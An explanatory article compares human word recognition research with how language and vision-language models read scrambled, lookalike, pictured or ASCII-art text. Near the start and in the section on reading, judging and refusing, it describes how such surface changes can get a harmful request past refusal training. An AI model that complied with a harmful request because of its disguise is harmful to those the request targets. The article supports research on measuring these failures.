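# Human word recognition and how AI models read visually encoded text

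## How people and models turn marks into words

Visual word recognition is the process of identifying a known word from marks on a page or screen. Psychologists have studied it since the 1880s, often by making reading difficult. They may show a word for a few hundredths of a second, swap two of its letters or hide part of it, then measure what readers still recognise. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also receive altered words, both as typed text and in pictures. Comparing how people and models read these words is relevant to safety because developers train models to decline harmful requests, and this training sometimes works less well when a request looks unusual.

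If someone asks a chatbot in ordinary typed English for help with a violent crime, the model refuses the request as harmful. The same person could swap letters within the words, replace some letters with lookalike characters, send a screenshot of the request, or build its words as large shapes out of rows of keyboard characters (ASCII art). These versions have the same content and differ only in surface form, the way the text is presented. A literate person may need longer to read some of them but will usually recognise the same request, whereas a model may refuse the plain version and answer another. The reason lies in how people and models get from marks to meaning.

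### From strokes to letters to words

The capital A and the small a have few strokes in common, yet readers treat them as one letter. According to Grainger (2024) in *Letters, Words, Sentences, and Reading*, a review of research on skilled adult readers, simple visual features combine into letters, which the reader first identifies as upper or lower case. The reader then derives abstract letter identities, which stay the same whatever the case, font or size. Readers process the letters of a word in parallel, within the limits of visual acuity, and use the letter identities together to recognize the word. They also keep the information about case, which helps to mark a proper name or the start of a sentence.

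Knowledge of words also affects how well people see letters. An experimenter might flash WORK on a screen, cover it with a pattern (a mask) and ask whether the last letter was K or D. Both answers make a word, so assuming the string was a word doesn't help a reader who saw only the first three letters. In 1969 the psychologist Gerald Reicher used this kind of test and found that people chose correctly more often when the letter had appeared in a word than in a jumble of letters or alone. This is called the word superiority effect. McClelland and Rumelhart (1981), in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, cite a typical result of 80% correct for letters in words and 65% for letters among number signs. The advantage over jumbled letters persists when the word mixes upper and lower case, which suggests that it comes from the letters rather than the word's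 familiar outline.

Massol and Grainger (2025) found a much larger difference in a recent replication, *Word superiority and sentence superiority effects in post-cued letter-in-string identification*. They showed French speakers single strings for half a second and then marked the position of the letter to report. Participants named 93.6% of letters correctly in words, 83.5% in pseudowords (pronounceable strings that are not words) and 52.8% in strings of consonants. However, they typed their answers freely, so a reader who had missed a letter could fill it in from the rest of the word, and guessing probably explains some of the 41-point gap between words and consonant strings. Reicher's two-way choice is meant to suppress such guesses, and *The Reicher-Wheeler paradigm in word recognition research* (Jordan, Akkaya and colleagues, 2024) warns that a range of publications have misrepresented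 this strength. Even with this method, Grainger points out, a person who sees PABLE may take it for TABLE and infer the B.

McClelland and Rumelhart built a computer simulation, the interactive activation model, to explain the effect. It has units for visual features, for each letter in each of four positions, and for 1,179 four-letter words. Every unit has an activation, a number that rises when compatible units are active and falls when incompatible ones are. The unit for an initial W and the unit for the word *work* support each other, for example, while *work* and *word* compete. When support outweighs conflict, the activation *a* of a unit changes from one time step to the next as follows:

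a(t + 1) = a(t) − θ[a(t) − r] + n(t)[M − a(t)]

Here r is the unit's resting level, which is slightly higher for common words, and θ is the rate at which activation decays back to that level. The net input n(t) is the weighted activation of supporting units minus that of conflicting units. M is the maximum activation, set at 1, and support adds less as a unit approaches it. When the net input is negative, the last bracket becomes [a(t) − m], where m is the minimum activation, set at −0.2.

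McClelland and Rumelhart give their model the word WORK with part of its last letter missing, so that the remaining strokes fit either K or R. The letter units for K and R rise together at first. *Work* is the only word that fits all the visible strokes, and its unit soon overtakes its competitors. Activation flows back from *work* to its letters, and by about the fourth time step K begins to pull ahead of R. K then climbs towards 0.8 while R stays well below. When a mask follows the word, the same feedback lifts its letters higher before the mask wipes them out. The simulation gave 81% correct for letters in words and 66% for letters among number signs.

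McClelland and Rumelhart searched for settings that would reproduce experiments of this kind, so the close match is weaker evidence than it seems. With a dim display and no patterned mask, the model produced a word advantage of 10 points, while people showed 5. The model's handling of pseudowords is more impressive because it uses no rules of pronunciation. The string MAVE partly activates 16 words, including *have* and *gave*, and their combined feedback strengthens its letters. A 2022 experiment, *Orthographic and feature-level contributions to letter identification*, supports the weight the model gives to context. Accuracy depended far more on whether a letter was in a word than on whether the two answer choices looked alike. Contrary to the study's hypothesis, visual similarity did not reduce accuracy more in consonant strings than in words.

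A known fault of the model is that it ties each letter to a fixed position, so it cannot explain the transposed-letter effect, the finding that readers treat *jugde* as more like *judge* than *jupte* is.

Brain research broadly supports the idea of a code that ignores much of a word's appearance. As a person learns to read, part of the cortex on the underside of the left hemisphere, called the visual word form area, comes to respond strongly to text. According to *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks* (Agrawal and Dehaene, 2024), this area responds in largely the same way to a word in different cases and positions, yet distinguishes anagrams such as RANGE and ANGER.

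The most direct evidence that reading depends on this region comes from electrical stimulation. *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia* (Marchive, Angelini and colleagues, 2025) reports on a woman who had electrodes in her brain to treat epilepsy. While current flowed at the edge of the area, her accuracy at reading single words fell from 96.3% to 58%. She could still name objects, read numbers and write, and she could often spell out the words she failed to read. "I can read the letters, but I can't make out the word," she said. Her letter reading also got worse. When letters were flashed in quick succession, she named 17 of 52, compared with 51 of 52 beforehand. This is a single patient, and the current also dampened responses to words at 11 of 32 other recording sites, so the effect involves a network rather than one spot.

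The visual word form area is also sensitive to how words look. In *A Matter of Font*, Labusch, Perea and colleagues (2026) showed 29 people brand names inside their logos. An unfamiliar font slowed responses by 39 milliseconds and raised activity in the area. A change of case slowed responses by 25 milliseconds, but the evidence on brain activity was inconclusive. Brand names are unusual because people nearly always see them in the same lettering. Researchers still disagree about what the region encodes. In *Visual Word Form Area demonstrates individual and task-agnostic consistency but inter-individual variability*, Mitchell, Fuentes-Jimenez and colleagues (2025) report that its size and exact location also vary considerably between people.

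### What a difference of milliseconds shows

Much of the evidence on altered words consists of response times. In lexical decision, a person judges as fast as possible whether a string of letters is a word. Masked priming adds a second string, the prime, which the person does not notice. The screen shows a row of hash marks, then the prime for about 50 milliseconds, then the target word, which replaces the prime and stays until the person responds. The priming effect is the difference in average response time between related and unrelated primes. Responses slow down as the number of wrong letters in the prime grows. Adelman and Trifonova (2026), in *Orthographic codes in visual word recognition*, give the example of the target DESIGN, to which people respond fastest after *desihn*, more slowly after *dewvgn*, and slowest after *dzbtkn*.

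If people respond 30 milliseconds faster after one prime than after another in an experiment with adequate controls, we can reasonably infer that the first prime supplied more of the information that the decision required. The 30 milliseconds does not measure how similar the prime and the target are to the human visual system, and Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2015) show why in *Context-dependent similarity effects in letter recognition*. Their participants saw a string such as ABI and then decided whether a second string was the same. A prime appeared for 40 milliseconds just before the second string. It was either HRL, whose letters resemble A, B and I, or DWG, whose letters do not.

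For one group, the strings that required the answer "different" used other letters, such as CZE. These people took an average of 465 milliseconds to respond after the similar prime and 495 after the dissimilar one. For the other group, the "different" strings used the letters of the similar primes, and the averages were 487 and 485. Both groups saw the same primes for the same length of time. Kinoshita and colleagues conclude that readers accumulate evidence for a particular decision, so the shape of an H counts in favour of an A only when the task doesn't require telling the two apart. A model with fixed connections between letters, such as interactive activation, does not readily produce this result.

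The task matters for whole words as well. Adelman and Trifonova took words with a repeated letter, such as REJECTS, and either removed or inserted letters. Removing a repeated letter led to faster responses than removing a unique one, but only in primed lexical decision. With insertions, repeated letters had an advantage in the same-or-different task and in unprimed lexical decision, but not in primed lexical decision. A claim that readers find two strings similar is therefore incomplete without the name of the task.

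A standard language model has no direct counterpart to a human response time, because it runs the same layers of computation for easy and hard words. Researchers therefore have to compare the human delay with something else, such as the model's accuracy or the probability it assigns to the correct word.

### Tokens and image patches

A language model receives typed text as tokens, which are numbered chunks of characters, often a word or part of one. Developers commonly build the list of tokens by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs together most often in a large body of text. As a result, frequent words become single tokens and rare strings are split into several. The model looks up a vector for each token, which is a long row of numbers learned in training.

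A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. Its encoder divides an image into small square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector. The encoder then combines information across patches and passes the result on in a form the language model can process alongside tokens. Text given to the model as an image instead of as tokens is called rendered text.

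In most systems that read text as tokens, lower-case *work* is common enough to be a single token. *Work* and *WORK* usually have different token numbers, so the model has to learn from their use that all three are forms of the same word. The misspelling *wrok* will probably split into two or more tokens that do not visibly resemble the token for *work*. A token does not list its letters, so a model knows how *work* is spelled only as far as it learned this in training. Tokenization discards font, size and colour but keeps exact character codes, so replacing the Latin O with its Cyrillic lookalike changes the tokens, even though a person sees no difference.

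In an image of the word WORK, a Latin O and a Cyrillic O have identical pixels. The image preserves font, colour and layout, at least until the system shrinks it so far that thin strokes blur. The system divides the image into a grid of patches without regard to letter boundaries, so it may cut the W in half or put parts of two letters into one patch. Only image input can preserve the half-erased K from the 1981 example. The encoder receives the K's strokes as partial evidence, much as a human eye does, whereas a typist has to choose K, R or some other character.

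Neither route has abstract letter identities built in, but an image network can learn something like them. Agrawal and Dehaene took a network trained to classify photographs into 1,000 categories and trained it further on 1,000 written words. It then recognised about 88% of test words in French and English across changes in case, font, size and position. Near the end of the network, the number of units that responded more to the learned script than to faces or objects rose from about 4 to between 40 and 100. This network only had to choose from a fixed set of categories, which is far easier than transcribing arbitrary text. Researchers test today's vision-language models on the same content presented as text and as an image, and call the difference in performance the modality gap.

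### Reading, judging and refusing

A model learns language and learns to refuse at different stages. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which includes misspellings, many languages, computer code and odd typography. Developers then train it on a much smaller collection of conversations, by showing it examples of good answers and refusals or by rewarding the responses that human or automated raters prefer. Most of this material is plainly typed. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that this difference in coverage explains some failures of refusal in the chatbots of that year. They used the term mismatched generalization for cases where pretraining has taught a model to understand a kind of input that its safety training never covered. A model cannot answer a request it cannot read, so their proposal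 implies that refusal should fail mainly on forms of text that the model can read but that its safety training left out.

Testing such a claim requires separating three steps that a simple count of refusals combines: the model must recover the words, judge that they make a harmful request, and decline. If a model mistakes a pictured request for a shopping list and replies with cooking tips, it has failed to read the request, but a careless count would record a failure to refuse. Another model might transcribe the request correctly, call it harmful when asked, and still comply.

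Each step needs its own measurement. For reading, researchers can measure transcription accuracy, which is how closely the text that a reader or model reports matches the text shown. For judging, they can ask the model in a separate question whether the request is harmful, or use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations to test what information they contain. Researchers need to measure both steps before the refusal rate can show what the model does with what it has read and judged. The three steps are distinctions between measurements, and a network need not carry them out one after another. The human experiments described above bear on reading, and the lexical decision times they record don't measure whether a reader finds a sentence dangerous.

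### What makes a comparison with human readers useful

Because resemblances between people and models are easy to find after the fact, a human finding is more useful when it yields a prediction about models that could turn out false. This requires comparable stimuli for both and a measure stated in advance. Ding, Yin and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing*. They covered the top or the bottom half of every word in a set of news articles and asked whether the loss of visual information would predict how much reading slowed.

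Their reasoning starts from a reader who takes repeated samples of a word until little doubt about it remains. If H(W) is the uncertainty about the word beforehand, φ the uncertainty at which the reader moves on, and I(W;E) the information about the word in one visual sample, then the number of samples k must satisfy:

k ≥ (H(W) − φ) / I(W;E)

If each sample carries less information, readers need more samples and therefore more time. The prediction would have failed if people had read the less informative halves just as quickly.

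Ding and colleagues recruited 54 English and 57 Chinese speakers, who read blurred text by moving a mouse pointer that brought a small area into focus. English readers spent about 70 milliseconds longer on each word when they could see only its top half than when they could see all of it, and another 90 milliseconds longer when they could see only its bottom half. For Chinese characters, the delays were 38 milliseconds with top halves and another 13 with bottom halves. To estimate how much information each half contained, the researchers gave images of the same words to several models. In both languages, estimates from the models they had trained on half-covered text put the conditions in the same order as the reading times, from whole words to top halves to bottom halves.

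People read connected articles while the models saw isolated words, so the stimuli were not fully matched. Qwen2.5-VL, a fairly small vision-language model that Alibaba released in 2025, identified 84.1% of English words from their top halves and 51.5% from their bottom halves without special training. The most striking difference between people and the model was in Chinese. The model identified only 5.2% of characters from their top halves and 3.2% from their bottom halves, while Chinese readers slowed down only modestly and still answered comprehension questions well above chance. Context must have helped the readers, but lack of training also lowered the model's scores. After training on half-covered characters, it identified 48.6% from the top halves and 44.3% from the bottom halves.

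## Transposed letters in human readers and image networks

Readers mistake *jugde* for *judge* more easily than they mistake *jupte* for *judge*. This transposed-letter effect shows that readers are flexible about the order of letters, though psychologists still disagree about why. Image networks trained to recognise words treat swapped letters in a partly similar way, so some researchers propose them as models of human reading.

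### The size of the effect

In lexical decision, the correct answer to both *jugde* and *jupte* is no. The effect is that people respond more slowly and make more mistakes on *jugde*, the string with the swap. Massol, Perea and colleagues (2026), in *Transposed-letter effects as a function of the location of transpositions*, showed French speakers six-letter strings for 150 milliseconds and then covered them with hash marks. When the altered letters were close to where people were looking, people accepted 20.3% of strings with a swap, such as *asbent* (from *absent*), but only 8.9% of strings with two replaced letters, such as *alpent*.

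In masked priming, the altered string comes first, and the effect is a faster response to the real word that follows. The Form Priming Project, which James Adelman and colleagues published in 2014, contains response times from more than 900 people for 420 six-letter words after 28 kinds of prime. Yin, Biscione and Bowers (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Trained to Identify Words Provide a Surprisingly Good Account*, list the average time each kind of prime saved compared with unrelated letters. Primes identical to the target word (*design* before DESIGN) saved 42.7 milliseconds. Primes with two neighbouring inner letters swapped (*desgin*) saved 31.4, and those with the two central letters replaced (*dewvgn*) saved 14.9.

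This tolerance has limits. The benefit fell to 20.2 milliseconds when one letter stood between the swapped pair (*degisn*) and to 9.9 when two did (*dgsien*). It nearly disappeared, at 2.9 milliseconds, when all the letters after the first were in reverse order (*dngise*).

A word with two letters swapped can also activate the original word's meaning. In *Does jugde activate COURT?* (2003), Perea and Lupker found that a masked *jugde* speeds people's responses to COURT, which is related to *judge* only in meaning.

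### The cost of reading jumbled sentences

In the early 2000s, a text in jumbled spelling spread by email. It claimed that research at Cambridge University had shown that the order of letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last letters are in place. No one at Cambridge had done such research. Matt Davis, of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, found some truth in the text because people often overlook these misspellings, but he also pointed to evidence that they slow reading.

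Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) provided that evidence in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* by varying where in a word the swapped letters fell. According to a summary in the blog post *jumbled letters*, people read normal sentences at 255 words a minute. They slowed to 227 (an 11% drop) with swaps in the middle of words, 189 (26%) with swaps at the end and 163 (36%) with swaps at the beginning. Readers still did fairly well on comprehension questions, so the swaps mainly affected their speed.

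Inner letters therefore tolerate more disorder than outer ones, as the popular claim says, but their order still matters. Disturbing the beginning of a word also does more harm than disturbing the end, a difference the claim ignores. White, Johnson and colleagues (2008) compared *rpoblem*, *porblem*, *probelm* and *problme* in *Eye movements when reading transposed text*, and also stressed the importance of a word's first letters.

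Davis and Lupker (2017), in *A backwards glance at words*, give a counterexample to the email's claim. They keep the first and last letters of each word and reverse the letters between them, so that *predicament* becomes *pnemacidert* and *central* becomes *cartnel*. A sentence in this spelling meets both of the email's conditions but seems somewhat harder to read than the email. They suggest that part of the difficulty comes from resemblance to other words, as *cartnel* also resembles *cartel*.

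In the Form Priming Project, which used masked priming, swapping two letters at either end of a word had about the same effect as swapping two inner letters. The priming benefit was 29.0 milliseconds when the first two letters were swapped (*edsign*), 32.5 when the last two were swapped (*desing*), and 31.4 for an inner swap. The first letters are therefore especially important in reading sentences but not in every task, and a model that matches people in one task may not match them in the other.

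### Four accounts of letter position

A model with fixed slots, such as interactive activation, has a separate detector for each letter in each position. JUGDE matches JUDGE in three of the five slots (J, U and E). JUPTE matches in the same three, so the model predicts no difference between them. The model does even worse with the prime *mdesign*. Every letter of DESIGN is one place too late, so no slots match when counted from the left, yet this prime sped people up by 26.7 milliseconds in the Form Priming Project.

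Open-bigram models represent a word by ordered pairs of letters instead of letter positions. The letters in a pair need not be neighbours, but the most cited version allows at most two letters between them. In that version, JUDGE contains nine pairs: JU, JD, JG, UD, UG, UE, DG, DE and GE. JUGDE lacks only DG, because its G comes before its D, while JUPTE has only JU and UE. These models predict a large transposed-letter effect because swapping the two letters preserves eight of the nine pairs and replacing them preserves two.

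The overlap model, which Pablo Gomez, Roger Ratcliff and Manuel Perea proposed in 2008, encodes each letter's position imprecisely, so a letter supports its own position most and neighbouring positions less. Suppose, using invented figures, that a letter gives 0.6 of its support to its own position and 0.2 to each adjacent one. The J, U and E in JUGDE then add 1.8 to the match with JUDGE, and the misplaced G and D add 0.2 each, for a total of 2.2. JUPTE gets only 1.8. The first letter's position is the most precise, which is consistent with how strongly swaps at the beginning of a word disrupt reading.

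The spatial coding model, which Colin Davis published in 2010, has detectors for letters that work in any position. For each letter of a known word, the model takes the difference *d* between its position in the string and its position in the word. In JUGDE this difference is 0 for J, U and E, +1 for D and −1 for G. The model centres a bell-shaped curve *f* on each difference, and the width of the curve represents uncertainty about position. Apart from an extra contribution from matching end letters, the match is the highest point of the average of these curves:

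match = max over x of [f(x − d₁) + f(x − d₂) + … + f(x − d₅)] / 5

If each curve has a height of 1 at its centre, J, U and E contribute 3/5 at x = 0 for both strings. The D and G of JUGDE add 2f(1)/5, while the P and T of JUPTE add nothing. If the curves are so narrow that f(1) is zero, the transposed-letter effect disappears. The model also handles *mdesign* well, because all six letters of *design* have a difference of +1 and their curves line up at x = 1. The overlap model defines positions in absolute terms and would count every one of those letters as misplaced.

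Open bigrams, overlap and spatial coding all explain why *jugde* resembles *judge*, so this example can't be used to choose between them. To find one that could, Davis and Lupker reversed the inner letters of COMPUTER to make *cetupmor*, and compared this prime with *cifagnar*, which shares only the outer letters of COMPUTER. Fixed slots give both primes a match of 2 out of 8. The standard open-bigram model also rates them as equally poor matches, because *cetupmor* has no open bigrams in common with *computer*. Spatial coding gives *cetupmor* a moderate match because some of its letters, such as U and P, are only one place away from their positions in *computer*.

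In ordinary masked priming, people responded 4 milliseconds faster after *cetupmor* than after *cifagnar*, a difference that could easily be chance. This result fits slots and open bigrams. Simulations showed that it also fits spatial coding, because a moderate match is not enough to produce priming in this task. Two other models that blur letter positions predicted gains of 13 and 52 milliseconds, which fit the data less well. Davis and Lupker then repeated the experiment but flashed the target word for 33 milliseconds before the prime, so that people began processing the target first. This time they responded 23 milliseconds faster after *cetupmor*. Spatial coding had predicted a gain, while slots and open bigrams had predicted none.

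Davis was testing his own model, but he used the settings he had published in 2010, so they were not adjusted to fit the new result. The experiment counts against the simplest form of open bigrams. It counts less strongly against a hybrid in which blurred letter positions sometimes activate a pair in reverse order, since *cetupmor* would then count as a partial match. None of these accounts treats vowels and consonants differently, although Massol and colleagues note that swapping consonants usually produces a larger effect than swapping vowels.

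### Vision or knowledge of letters

If the effect comes from uncertainty about where things are, it should be larger where vision is poorer, and it should also occur with objects other than letters. Open bigrams, however, are part of an orthographic code that people acquire by learning to read. Good evidence supports a visual contribution. When Massol and colleagues shifted their strings to move the altered letters further from the point of fixation, people accepted 45.2% of the strings with a swap, more than twice as many as before. Errors on the strings with replaced letters hardly changed, at 10.2%. The added distance had made the order of the letters harder to see without making the letters much harder to identify. A second experiment with capital letters gave the same pattern.

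Transposition effects also occur with digits, symbols, musical notes and geometric shapes, and in baboons and children who cannot yet read. In *A stringent test of visuospatial position uncertainty accounts of letter position coding*, Romero-Ortells, Baciero and colleagues (2024) list these findings but add that the effect is larger for letters than for digits when people judge whether two strings are the same. General uncertainty about position doesn't explain that difference.

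In their own experiment, they split *cholocate* into CHO, LO, CA and TE and put each syllable on its own line, alternately to the left and to the right, so that the swapped L and C were on different lines, each at the start of a syllable. A version of the overlap model adapted to this layout predicted that the effect would vanish. But Spanish speakers still accepted 16.8% of the strings with swapped letters as words, compared with 4.1% when the two letters were replaced instead of swapped (*chotonate*).

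Other attempts to make the order of letters more obvious have also failed to remove the effect. In *Do Grading Gray Stimuli Help to Encode Letter Position?* (2021), Perea, Baciero and colleagues printed each letter darker than the one before it, so that its shade showed its position. American students confused *jugde* with *judge* as much as they did when all the letters were the same grey. Perea and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment in which letters appeared one at a time for 200 milliseconds each, so their order was unambiguous. The effect on response times shrank but was still 75 milliseconds.

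Extra time reduces these errors. In *How time shapes letter position flexibility*, Romero-Ortells, Perea and colleagues (2026) left each string on the screen and made people wait for a signal before responding. In one experiment, with the critical letters also in bold, people made errors on 10.9% of strings with swapped letters and 1.7% of those with replaced letters after a 750-millisecond wait. After 1,500 milliseconds, the error rates were 4.4% and 2.4%, and 18 of the 40 participants showed no transposed-letter effect. Romero-Ortells and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about letter position fades and that the small remaining effect comes from an orthographic code such as open bigrams.

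One of their arguments is that at the longer delay, people no longer responded faster to common words than to rare ones, but the transposed-letter effect persisted. They take this to mean that the remaining errors were not early decisions that people had held back until the signal. However, the transposed-letter effect persisted only in error rates. In response times, it fell from 27 milliseconds at the short delay to −1 at the long one, so they are comparing response times for one effect with error rates for the other. The experiments with zigzag and one-at-a-time letters provide stronger evidence for an orthographic contribution. Overall, the evidence favours accounts that combine blurred vision with a code specific to letters.

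Braille provides another way to test the transposed-letter effect without vision. In 2021, Perea and colleagues cited a minimal effect among braille readers as support for a visual explanation. But a 2022 experiment found that people blind from birth do show the effect when reading by touch, which again suggests that vision is only part of the cause.

### The objection from Hebrew

Ram Frost, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has argued that theorists of letter order mistake a feature of European languages for a general law of reading. Most Hebrew words contain a root of three consonants that carries the core meaning, and the same consonants in another order often form a different root. For example, q-b-r is the root of the verb "to bury", and b-q-r is the root of "to visit". A Hebrew reader who overlooked swapped letters would often read the wrong word. Swaps disrupt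 reading more in Hebrew than in English, and Frost concludes that readers learn how much disorder they can tolerate in their language.

The main reply is that this difference depends on the task. According to Agrawal and Dehaene, transposed letters do more harm in Semitic languages only when people have to look up words in memory. Readers of Hebrew and Arabic show the usual transposed-letter effect when they merely judge whether two strings are the same. The early code for letters may therefore be equally imprecise about order in all these languages, with exact order needed only later, when the reader matches the code to a word. If so, the difference is not evidence against theories about the early code, but much of Frost's point still holds because ordinary reading consists of looking up words. A model that tolerates transposed letters as English readers do may still be a poor model of Hebrew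 readers.

### A model that adds up letters

Slots, bigrams and blurred positions all treat letters as abstract symbols. Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020), in *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*, proposed that letter shapes and simple addition might explain the reading of jumbled words. They first asked people to find one odd letter among 15 copies of another. A slow search means that the two letters look alike. From the search times they placed every letter in a space with ten dimensions and treated each dimension as an artificial neuron. They assumed that a neuron's response to a string is a weighted sum of its responses to the letters:

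r(AB) = w₁ · r(A) + w₂ · r(B)

With equal weights, AT and TA would produce the same response. If the first letter has a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, a neuron that responds to A with 1 and to T with 0 gives 0.6 for AT and 0.4 for TA. The model therefore distinguishes the two strings but still represents them as similar. When the weights are nearly equal, swapping letters changes the response very little, whereas replacing them with new letters can change it a lot.

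The model predicted how hard people found 1,176 searches among two-letter strings, with a correlation of 0.85. Because people's own results were not fully consistent, the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach was about 0.90. The model's errors were no larger for familiar pairs such as TH than for rare ones, which is evidence against special detectors for common pairs, at least in visual search.

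Agrawal and colleagues then tested the model on lexical decision, where people should take longer to reject a string close to a real word. They fitted the model's weights to the response times for 450 nonwords and obtained a correlation of 0.70, against a ceiling of 0.84. Because a flexible model can fit noise, they also fitted it to half of the participants and tested it on the other half, which gave a correlation of 0.56. A standard count of the edits that separate a nonword from a word reached 0.33, and a combination of word frequency, letter frequency and similar factors reached 0.35. A simplified version of the letter model with only five adjustable numbers reached 0.48.

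With weights from a visual search experiment instead of newly fitted ones, the correlation was 0.39. The principle carried over between tasks, but the importance of each letter position had to be estimated again. The model also starts from human judgements of how similar letters look, so it describes human perception and cannot read an image.

### Networks that learn letter order from pictures

The networks that Agrawal and Dehaene retrained on words had to learn about letters and their order from pixels. To find out how they did this, Agrawal and Dehaene examined the units that responded more strongly to words than to objects. For each unit, they found the letter that produced the strongest response, say O, and a letter that produced almost none, say X. They then showed it strings such as XOXX, varying both the string's position in the image and the O's position in the string. This test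 distinguishes units that respond whenever the O is at a particular spot in the image from units that code order, which respond when the O is, for example, second in the string, wherever the string appears.

All the word-selective units in the first layer were tied to fixed positions in the image. Near the end of the network, only 3.4% were, and 83.1% coded order. These order-coding units represented a letter's position relative to the edges of the word. For example, one might respond most to a certain letter in first place and another to a certain letter in second-to-last place. This code grew out of units in earlier layers that responded to a letter next to a blank space, such as J with a space on its left. Agrawal and Dehaene call these units space bigrams because they are open bigrams in which one character is a space. To confirm the role of the space, they inserted gaps between the letters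 of a string. The early units then responded to their letter after any gap, while later units still responded only when it was first in the whole string.

Units for letters near the edges of a word encoded position more precisely than units for middle letters. Swapping letters in the middle of a word therefore changes such a network's code less than swapping letters at either end, much as inner swaps disturb human readers less. The network learned this difference in precision from training on pictures of words with spaces around them.

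The networks only learned to sort images into categories, so they cannot show how the transposed-letter effect changes with the reader's task. Agrawal and Dehaene trained them on French, English, Chinese, Telugu and Malayalam, and expect any differences between languages to follow from the words in the training data. If that is right, a network trained on Hebrew should become more sensitive to the order of root letters. Testing this would bear directly on Frost's objection, but they did not train any network on a Semitic language.

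Yin and colleagues compared a wider range of networks directly with human priming. Seven were convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detectors all over an image. Four were vision transformers, which relate every patch of an image to every other, as the image encoders of most vision-language models do. All had learned to classify photographs before Yin and colleagues trained them to recognise 1,000 words, including the 420 targets of the Form Priming Project, in varied fonts, sizes and positions. Every network reached at least 98% accuracy.

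In place of response times, the researchers used the similarity of a network's activations. They presented each prime and its target as separate images and recorded the activations A and B in the layer before the output. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two:

similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

A value of 1 means that the two patterns of activation point in the same direction. Yin and colleagues averaged these values for each of the 28 kinds of prime and checked whether the networks ranked the kinds in the same order as people did. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs of kinds ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. The convolutional networks scored between 0.49 and 0.71, and the transformers between 0.25 and 0.38. If there are no ties, the best convolutional network agreed with people on about 86% of pairs, and the transformers agreed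 on 63% to 69%.

Raw pixel similarity did not correlate significantly with human priming, so overlap of ink alone does not explain the result. Convolutional networks trained on photographs but not words did much worse than those trained on English words, so the architecture alone does not explain it either. Although no one had designed the word-trained networks for reading, they matched or beat most of the psychological models, including spatial coding and open bigrams. Unlike models with abstract letter codes, they can also reflect the visual similarity of letters.

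The convolutional networks' one consistent failure was with primes that were only half of the word, such as *des* for DESIGN. These primes still sped people up by 25.8 milliseconds, but all the networks predicted a far smaller effect. Several psychological models had the same problem to a smaller degree.

### Why a good fit does not show a shared mechanism

Jeffrey Bowers, who co-wrote this comparison, is a prominent critic of the view that networks which predict human data must work as people do. Two systems can use different information and still give similar results if the two kinds of information usually occur together. For example, many convolutional networks identify objects mainly by texture, while people rely on shape. Texture and shape go together in photographs, so a network that uses texture can still predict the brain activity of a person who uses shape. Bowers and his colleagues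 have supported this argument with simulations in which networks designed to recognise objects differently from people still predicted brain responses well.

Yin and colleagues reply that their own test is harder to pass by accident, because psychologists chose its 28 kinds of prime to distinguish between theories of letter order. This is a fair point, but open bigrams and spatial coding, two incompatible theories of how readers represent order, both do about as well on the test as many of the networks. At most one of the two theories can be right, so a correlation in this range cannot identify the mechanism.

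Interventions give stronger evidence. Yin and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Thomas Hannagan, Agrawal, Dehaene and Laurent Cohen removed word-selective units from a network. This specifically impaired the network's reading, as injury to the visual word form area does in people. The result supports the idea that a specialised part of both the network and the brain recognises words, but it does not show how that part codes the order of letters.

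Testing the networks against human findings they were never built to match is also useful. In people, the transposed-letter effect grows when the swapped letters are further from the point of fixation and shrinks when readers have more time. The networks in these experiments process the whole image at the same sharpness and in a single pass. To reproduce these results, they would need something like a fovea, the small central area of sharp vision in the eye, and a way to accumulate evidence over time.

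## Scrambled words in language models

Image networks learn the order of letters from pixels, so swapping two letters changes only part of their input. A language model that reads typed text receives tokens, and one swap can replace every token in a word. Language models still recover many scrambled words, and researchers have traced this recovery through the models' layers.

### What a swap does to the tokens

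Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, built several tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. The one they trained on ordinary English Wikipedia text keeps *trust* as a single token. They trained another on text with the inner letters of words rearranged. It splits the scrambled form *trsut* into *t* and *rsut*, but because of its training it keeps some common scrambled words whole, such as *pelope* for *people*. An ordinary tokenizer, without this training, would probably split more scrambled words.

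A person sees *trsut* as a slightly misspelled *trust*, but a language model receives two token numbers, neither of which is the number for *trust*. In human priming experiments, the further a scrambled prime's letters are from their original places, the less it helps people recognize the word. Token numbers don't reflect how similar two spellings are. *Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that at a model's lowest layer, the representation of a scrambled word was unrelated to that of the original, even when the scrambling was mild.

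In 2023, Qi Cao and colleagues reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, restored heavily scrambled text almost perfectly. They compared only its input and output, so their study didn't show how it did this.

### Joining the pieces of a word

Swapping letters in a word usually splits it into several tokens as well as putting its letters in the wrong order. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied these effects separately in Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta. They first split single-token words into pieces without changing the letters, such as *ca* and *ts* for *cats*. For more than 80% of words, the model's middle-layer activations at the last piece matched the original word more closely than any other token. When the researchers swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted a letter or inserted one, the figure fell to about 40%. Misspelling therefore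 disrupts the model's word recognition much more than splitting alone.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, examined how the same model joins the pieces. It rebuilds *poor* from *po* and *or* but fails to rebuild *error* from *err* and *or*. They copied the output of one component from a successful run into a failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. Copying the output of attention in the second layer had the largest effect, closing 53% of the gap on average. Attention lets a token take in information from other tokens. The next part of the layer, a small feed-forward network, combines this information with the last piece.

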